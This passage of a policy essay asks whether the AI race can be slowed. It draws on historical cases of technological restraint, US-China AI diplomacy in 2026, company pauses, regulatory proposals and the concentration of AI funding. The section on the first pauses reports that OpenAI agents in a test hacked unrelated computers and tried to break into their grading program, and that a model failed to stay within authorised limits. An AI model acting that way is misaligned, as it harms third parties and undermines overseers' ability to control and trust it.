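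Japan did not leave AI altogether after the Fifth Generation. The ministry lost faith in that approach and tried another. *Fifth Generation Computer*, an encyclopaedia article, describes a neural-network project in the 1990s with a similar level of funding, so its claim that the ministry stopped funding large computer projects after the Fifth Generation is too strong.

### Technologies that people held back from

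None of these governments tried to stop AI, so other cases are needed to show whether a country can deliberately give up a technology that others might continue to develop.

AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a resisted temptation as a case where somebody could expect substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops a product because nobody would buy it, or a government that abandons a weapon because it doesn't work.

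Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, introduces three AI Impacts case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, but large countries have mostly left it alone, partly because many scientists oppose even the research. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have shown sooner which covid vaccines worked, but health authorities made little use of them.

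These examples count against the strongest form of the inevitability claim, that people always build whatever would be profitable. They can't show how often restraint succeeds, because the project's aim is to collect successes. They are also weak evidence about rivalry. A country that did without challenge trials got its vaccines later, but it had no reason to fear conquest by a country that used them. The supersonic airliner, the Moon landings and biological weapons are closer to the AI race, because each involved competing governments.

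### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed the year before to build Concorde, and the American airline Pan Am was taking options on it. The US government was to pay most of the development cost, and Boeing won the contract. By March 1971 both Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had flown. President Nixon urged Congress to protect American leadership in aviation, but Congress ended the funding.

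Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. People under the flight path would have suffered the boom without benefiting from the aircraft, which is the kind of harm AI Impacts has in mind. But many members of Congress thought the airliner was a bad use of public money, so its cancellation is only a partial case of resisted temptation.

The American opponents of supersonic airliners were right about the money. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only fourteen of the aircraft went into airline service, and Britain and France never recovered what they had spent. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747. The United States had stopped developing a supersonic airliner while two rival programmes continued, lost very little by doing so, and never resumed.

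In 1964 Britain's new Labour government tried to cancel Concorde but found that the treaty with France had no withdrawal clause. Britain's commitment to France, rather than fear of the Americans, kept the programme alive.

Supporters of the airliner, like those of AI, warned that other countries might take the lead. But few airlines wanted such an aircraft at its full cost, whereas AI companies already have large and growing sales. The two cases would be more alike if investors decided that those sales would never cover the cost of new models. A larger difference is that the airliner had hardly any military value, and falling behind meant losing some export orders. Cheating was not an issue, because nobody had agreed to stop development and no country could have sold an airliner in secret.

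### Apollo

The American Moon programme grew out of rivalry more directly than anything in the history of AI, but its funding began to fall before the race was won. NASA's budget peaked at more than 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966, three years before the first landing, as the main development work neared completion and the Vietnam War grew more expensive. After the landing NASA cancelled three planned missions, and the last crew to walk on the Moon left in December 1972. The Soviet Union's giant Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights, and the Soviet government gave up the project in the mid-1970s.

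Americans had paid to reach the Moon first, and once they had, the rivalry gave them no reason to keep going. If the AI race had a similar finish line, the winner might cut its spending after crossing it. Arbel and Tokson deny that it has one. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, contrasts the AI race with reaching orbit or landing on the Moon, which were clear events that gave the public a sense of closure.

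Governments have no natural point at which to stop a race that nobody can finish, so rivalry could sustain AI for longer than it sustained Apollo. But voters and legislators may tire of paying for a contest in which they never see a result. Politicians could also choose a milestone and declare victory, since no one has the authority to contradict them.

Apollo had no paying customers apart from the government, so no one else could take over when Congress lost interest, whereas AI does have other customers. The Moon landings brought more prestige than military power, and a Soviet leader could accept defeat without fearing for his country's survival. Aschenbrenner thinks the loser of a race to superintelligence could not. Apollo was also easy to observe, because each side could follow the other's large rockets and hundreds of millions of people watched the first landing on television.

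### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned developing or possessing such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

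Supporters of the race argument can take this as a warning, because the United States held back and its rival used the opportunity to get ahead. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he left for the United States, later recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed the American announcement. If so, the Soviet scientists thought they were still in a race after the United States had left it. In the assurance game, holding back helps a country only if its rival believes it has done so, and Nixon's public announcement was not enough to convince the Soviet scientists.

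The American case supports the opposite conclusion. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a possible violation in 1980 but did not restart its own weapons programme. It was holding back alone, the worst position in the prisoner's dilemma, and it continued to do so after it had grounds for suspicion.

The United States could give up biological weapons because being without them was not very bad. American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and military planners doubted that germs, which are slow and hard to aim, would be much use in battle. Nixon's advisers had also heard the argument that the United States would gain by discouraging a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. Much of the American restraint was therefore self-interest, and AI Impacts' definition would exclude that part.

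AI differs on all these points. Nobody profits from germ weapons, so no industry lobbied to keep them, but AI companies would resist a halt. Armed forces already find AI useful, for example in choosing targets. Nuclear weapons might still protect a country that fell behind, unless superintelligence could find and destroy them, as Aschenbrenner fears. Whether the American example of 1969 applies to AI depends most on that disputed claim.

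Cheating on limits on AI might be somewhat easier to detect than cheating on the ban on germ weapons. Soviet scientists hid their work inside an organisation that also made vaccines and medicines, and a germ laboratory can be small. Satellites can find the data centres needed to train the largest AI models, which use as much electricity as a city. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and an inspector would need access to the computers to find out.

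## How China, the United States and the labs respond to proposals to slow down

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted germ weapons before Nixon ended the American program. It is less clear that the United States and China want the same thing from AI. If China isn't trying to build AGI, an American slowdown would concede less than advocates of racing fear. The argument that the race is self-fulfilling also depends on what China wanted at the start.

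### What China wants from AI

The AI+ Initiative is China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, and Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. Like the Internet+ programme of 2015, it aims to spread a technology across many industries, and its most urgent purposes are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention general AI, but only as something to "explore development paths" for. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may simply mean AI with many uses.

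China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way will want to spread it quickly, but has little reason to believe that whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else.

A government can hide its aims behind published documents, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the biological weapons convention. Its conduct is better evidence of them, and Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power. A state project to reach AGI by training ever larger models would need that control.

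Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies spend far less on it than American ones do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market listing. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its listing in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Zhipu may not be typical, since Alibaba can draw on its shopping and cloud businesses. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees a similar difference across the industry, with American companies putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres while Chinese developers compete on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration".

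It is hard to tell how much of this is restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Labs that are slowed by shortages rather than by choice might behave differently if chips became plentiful. Some Chinese scientists have objections to scaling that more chips wouldn't change. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models are the way to AGI, and shares Andrew Yao's view that AGI has to be able to act in the physical world.

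Low spending has not left Chinese models far behind. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 per cent in 2024 to 1.7 per cent by February 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. China's closeness may matter more to an American official than its aims, because a country a year behind could take the lead if the leader stopped for long enough, even if it had not set out to win.

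### Whether American policy changed what China does

If any American action made China race, it was probably the chip controls of October 2022. Hass thinks they set off a national campaign for self-reliance. He agrees with his critics that China was pursuing self-reliance long before then, but says the effort grew and sped up afterwards. He gives no figures for this. In the same collection, Melanie Sisson says that DeepSeek trained its first model under American restrictions, and she takes its success as a warning that such restrictions have limits.

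One later development supports Hass. After the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under licence, few Chinese buyers came forward, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026. He explained that the Chinese were trying to "build out their own chip stack". If the controls had only interrupted China's purchases, loosening them should have brought the orders back. China now seems to want its own chips whatever the United States offers, which one would expect if American conduct had permanently changed Chinese policy, but also if China had always meant to replace American suppliers. Wanting its own chips also doesn't show that China wants superintelligence.

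American race talk has had some effect on debate inside China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one comment, but it describes how American officials could help cause a race by announcing one, because the Chinese officials most likely to oppose it would lose the argument at home.

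R. David Edelman, another of the Brookings contributors, describes a contrasting episode. Around 2020, serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing each suspected the other side of putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons, even though everyone knew that the AI of the time was unreliable. Unofficial talks continued under US presidents of both parties when formal contacts had stopped, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly pledged to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. So the two governments can correct a dangerous belief about each other without much trust. This belief was easier to correct than most because neither side thought it would gain by being the first to put AI in control of its nuclear weapons, whereas many people think there is something to gain by being first to AGI.

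### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the second meeting, in Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that analysts expected the talks to matter more in the long run than the tariff truce extended at the same meeting. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained which incidents would call for a warning or what a warning would contain.

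Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline doesn't limit what either side builds, but it could help prevent a war. If, say, an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, Beijing could tell Washington that it hadn't ordered the attack. The channel might even make racing more attractive by making accidents less dangerous. But each use would give one government some evidence that the other was honest about its failures, and the outcome of the assurance game depends on such evidence.

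In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He presented them as a way to manage competition, which he expected to continue. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

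Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said on American television the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua was less specific, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as saying that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

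Trump gave NBC an even vaguer account. He said that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when the interviewer asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report of the interview, also describes a joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. So the three governments could agree on a text when they wanted to, but they didn't write one about AI.

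The understanding is therefore weaker than the nuclear pledge of 2024, which both presidents published. It may also be loose enough that an officer with ten seconds to approve a target would count as "a person involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on its recommendations.

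The agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, so it does not restrict AI development even if both sides honour it. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it". Reuters reported in November that it expected a fourth meeting between the two leaders at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

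Within a few months, the two rival governments set up regular talks and an incident channel and reached a rough understanding about war, which suggests that rivals can cooperate to some extent. But both leaders accepted only measures that would not slow either country down, which could support the view that an agreed halt is unachievable.

### The first pauses

The pressure to slow down came mainly from the companies. Anthropic had seemed to rule out pausing alone. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy so that any decision to pause would depend on its lead over competitors, which applies the argument from rivalry to a company.

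In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

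In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and at the end of that month Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

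None of these companies waited for its rivals to pause too. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, each would have carried on. But a model that attacks strangers' computers harms the public and also exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. Pausing alone can be profitable when the danger is immediate and falls on the company itself. A company might not pause alone over a danger that was years away or that would fall on everybody equally.

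### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a more lasting change, with companies improving their models slowly enough for work on preventing harm to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress faster and faster, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what stronger systems might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over huge numbers of computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

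Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Amodei set out four levels of ambition for that agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modeled on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles.

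Amodei did not want China to catch up during a slowdown. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". He asked for tighter chip controls, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He thought a global pause was unlikely. An earlier Anthropic paper about AI leadership in 2028 also urged democracies to keep their lead.

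As in Aschenbrenner's essay, the proposal would use a lead over China to make time for safety work. But it calls for China's cooperation in a plan meant to keep China behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, rejected the essay as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This response to a slowdown on American terms is poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to one that bound both countries equally, since neither government has proposed such a slowdown.

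The New Indian Express article tests the essay against a game from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The game has two unequal players, a leader and a laggard. Four quantities determine which of four situations they end up in: how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure they are that there is any prize to win. Both may prefer to pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, as in the assurance game. In the fourth situation, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it.

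According to the article, Amodei treats the world as if it were in the last of these, and wants chip controls to stop the sprint. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it thinks a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it think so. If the model is right, Amodei should have written less about chips and more about showing Beijing what had gone wrong in American laboratories. This may not hold outside the model, because a country with too few chips to catch up has less reason to try. But the two policies do conflict, since Chinese officials are less likely to believe warnings from people who are also trying to keep them behind.

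### How the industry and its critics replied

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that labs needed to "pace the frontier", and committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. In November his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in which he warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path". In January 2025, as head of another company, Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win the AI war. Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

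Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's account of hiring suggests why employees' views might influence a company that ignores its critics. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top", as he calls it, is a reason to expect that competition can sometimes make companies more careful, but he gives no figures for the strength of the effect, and he benefits if people believe that Anthropic leads the race.

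thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to set this example, and that others then copy the racing as well as the safety. Amodei accepts part of this, since he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Here a company that fears the race makes it faster, much as the critics of the race story say governments do.

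In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because laws can change what is profitable to build. But he doubts that the companies should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its head, proposed to slow everyone down, and that it was about to sell shares to the public.

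### Whether anyone lost ground by pausing

If companies that hold back lose ground as quickly as the rivalry argument implies, those that paused in 2026 should have fallen behind. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Yet in September Alberto still described the most advanced AI as the business of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and doubted that anyone else would catch up.

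OpenAI also says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company used this as an argument for common standards, so OpenAI had a motive to stress the disadvantage. Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article that is hostile to Amodei, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI may have lost customers as a result, and news that its revenue had stalled unsettled investors in December, but nobody has shown that the pause was responsible.

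On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back again and had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was still unsatisfactory in January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models to safety and security work, that more than 100 others are following, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its software. Smaller research projects have continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

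Amodei called six weeks a substantial concession. If an American company leads its Chinese competitors by six to twelve months, a six-week stop uses up between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate held and all work on a new model stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. The delay would therefore offset only a small part of the acceleration.

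Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training really starts, so they can't check either. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Meanwhile, the company released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches does believe that some date moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The independent evaluators that Anthropic has begun to let in could in principle confirm the dates, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step.

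Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, partly because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

The evidence on whether companies fall behind when they pause is mixed. Both companies say pausing set them back, but the setback was small enough that they stayed among the leaders. The latest delay affects a model that customers won't see for months, so its effect on Anthropic's position won't be clear until later.

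None of this resembles a retreat from AI. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion when it announced its delay, and it moved its engineers to other work within the company, whereas Edinburgh's scientists lost their posts after 1973 and went abroad. The pauses are evidence that companies can stop for a few weeks without a treaty, which is compatible with the inevitability claim. They also show that at least some of the people who would have to stop under an agreed halt are willing to consider it.

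### Rules that would bind rivals too

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Short of that, he wants Congress to regulate the leading developers. They would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Outside testers would examine the model, and a public authority could block it if its safeguards didn't match its abilities.

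Amodei's most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with no human involvement. Anthropic now waits fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next.

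A law like this would treat American companies alike, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it, but it would not bind China. If all work stopped during each wait, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be smaller because companies could continue other research, but it would recur with every generation of models. This is why Amodei ties the slowdown at home to chip controls and an agreement with Beijing.

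OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which the industry would raise as its safeguards improved. Developers would have to show that they could control a model before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what the model did. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company published its own perplexity results although competitors could learn from them.

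Both companies are in effect asking for a penalty on any company that keeps racing while others slow down. This could turn their prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. Critics see a more selfish motive. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that rules only rich laboratories can afford to meet would let the leaders shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. These objections give smaller companies and their investors a reason to fight the rules, on top of the fear of China, though they don't show that the rules would fail to slow AI.

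### Congress after the midterm elections

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a size the largest models had passed by 2023. The bill would bar anyone from training or modifying such a system, or releasing one not already released, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

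The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government acted. A president who wanted AI development to resume would have to staff a department he might prefer not to have, and refusing would prolong the pause.

On 3 November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's sponsors, called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. In the same elections, voters rejected data centres in several local ballots, mainly because they were worried about electricity bills and noise. Opposition to AI can therefore slow its growth even among people who aren't thinking about superintelligence or China.

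Both bills were still in committee when the year's last weeks began, and they lapse when the new Congress meets in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI 'catastrophe for humanity'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his then. Trump could veto any such bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. His administration has ruled out compulsory licensing of new models, and in September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures such as outside audits. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, another Associated Press report, predicts some Republican support for new rules, but also a struggle.

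If the House bill became law, the United States would stop its most advanced work without waiting for China, which no American government would do according to the rivalry argument. So far Congress has come no closer to this than a proposal by members of a party that does not hold the presidency, and supporters of racing can reasonably count that in their favour. But the elections have put the proposal's sponsors in the majority, and the companies' own warnings have made it harder to dismiss the sponsors as ignorant about AI.

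## How independent the funders of AI are

Congress would have to pass a law to stop American AI research, and a president could veto it, but investors can stop funding the research at any time. Having many funders protects the research well if they would leave for separate reasons, but much less if a single event could drive most of them out.

### Ten funders and one shock

Suppose ten funders pay for a field, and each has a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing within the next few years. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withdraw is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

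Suppose a shock that would affect all ten funders, such as a jump in interest rates, has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Each funder has a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing if it happens and a 15 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each funder's overall chance of withdrawing is then 30 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. The chance that all ten withdraw is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.15¹⁰, or about 7 per cent, which is roughly twelve thousand times higher than if each had the same 30 per cent chance but withdrew independently. Studying the funders one at a time would not reveal this difference. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

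A winter can happen without every funder leaving. The chance that at least eight of the ten withdraw is about 1 in 600 if they are independent and 19 per cent if they are exposed to the same shock. A field with a single funder would have a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, so on these numbers, having ten funders who share the shock reduces the risk by only a little over a third. With a hundred funders, the chance that at least eighty withdraw is 20 per cent, the same as the chance of the shock, so the extra ninety don't reduce the risk further. One very large funder that the shock didn't affect would protect the field better than those ninety.

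### Where the money comes from

The biggest funders are four American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) goes mainly on data centres and chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts it at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier, and at $720 to $740 billion for the whole year. The table compares the plans he collected in January and October. The last column shows the cash each company had left in the third quarter after its investments, using Financial Times figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

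| | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Cash left, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

Amazon told investors in October that it expected to spend "meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars together next year unless the industry agrees to slow down. Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in.

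These four companies used to be the best example of independent funders. They earn most of their money from advertising, shopping and software, and until recently they could build data centres without depending on lenders. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) relays a Reuters analysis of the same four and Oracle, another large builder of data centres. In the first nine months of 2026 the five spent $556.9 billion on investment and took in $542.9 billion from their operations, the first time since 2011 that their investment had exceeded their operating cash. They made up some of the difference by cutting purchases of their own shares by 83 per cent, and they also sold $218 billion of bonds. Alphabet plans to raise a further $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion. A credit squeeze that these companies could once have ignored would now affect them.

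Companies such as Amazon would survive another AI winter because they could build less. But if Amazon protected itself by cancelling data centres, it would still have withdrawn as a funder of AI.

AI may also be weakening one of the businesses that pay for it. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third. Some investors fear that people are asking chatbots what they used to ask Google. Alphabet's managers admit that AI answers don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

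Lenders have become much more important. Morgan Stanley expects borrowers worldwide to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice last year's total, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026), an investor's commentary. That sum overlaps with the cloud companies' spending, since they are among the borrowers. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money to companies without going through a bank, provide a growing share of the lending. The investment firm Carlyle thinks these funds could end up financing about $1 trillion of AI computing, equal to more than half of everything they now manage, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report. Carlyle advised them to set limits before that happened.

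A credit downgrade can force some lenders to sell a company's bonds even if they have not changed their minds about it. Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds that rating agencies consider fairly safe. Oracle's rating is near the bottom of that range, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank has warned that a downgrade could force such funds to sell, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. Oracle expects to invest $90 to $95 billion in its current financial year and to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares, IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports. It is building data centres for OpenAI and Meta, so a decision by one rating agency could raise the cost of computing for two leading developers.

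Venture capital funds and stock market investors finance the developers themselves. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, about as much as the American government spent rescuing its car industry after 2008.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, hold shares in the same companies. Abu Dhabi set up an AI investment company, MGX, in 2024, and it has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Funds from Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic. The Gulf states depend mainly on oil and gas, so they could keep investing after American investors had run short of money. But they chose the same few developers as other investors, and would have the same reason to stop if those developers disappointed them.

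Nearly all of these funders expect customers to repay them eventually. The research firm Gartner estimates that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030, but that businesses and consumers will spend only $3.6 trillion on AI by then, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Gartner's target includes a 12 per cent return, so revenue could fall well short of it without investors losing their money. A five-year forecast for such a young industry could also be badly wrong. If it is close to right, the shortfall would affect the cloud companies, the lenders and the Gulf funds at about the same time.

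### Nvidia and CoreWeave

The dealings between Nvidia and CoreWeave show how circular financing works in practice.

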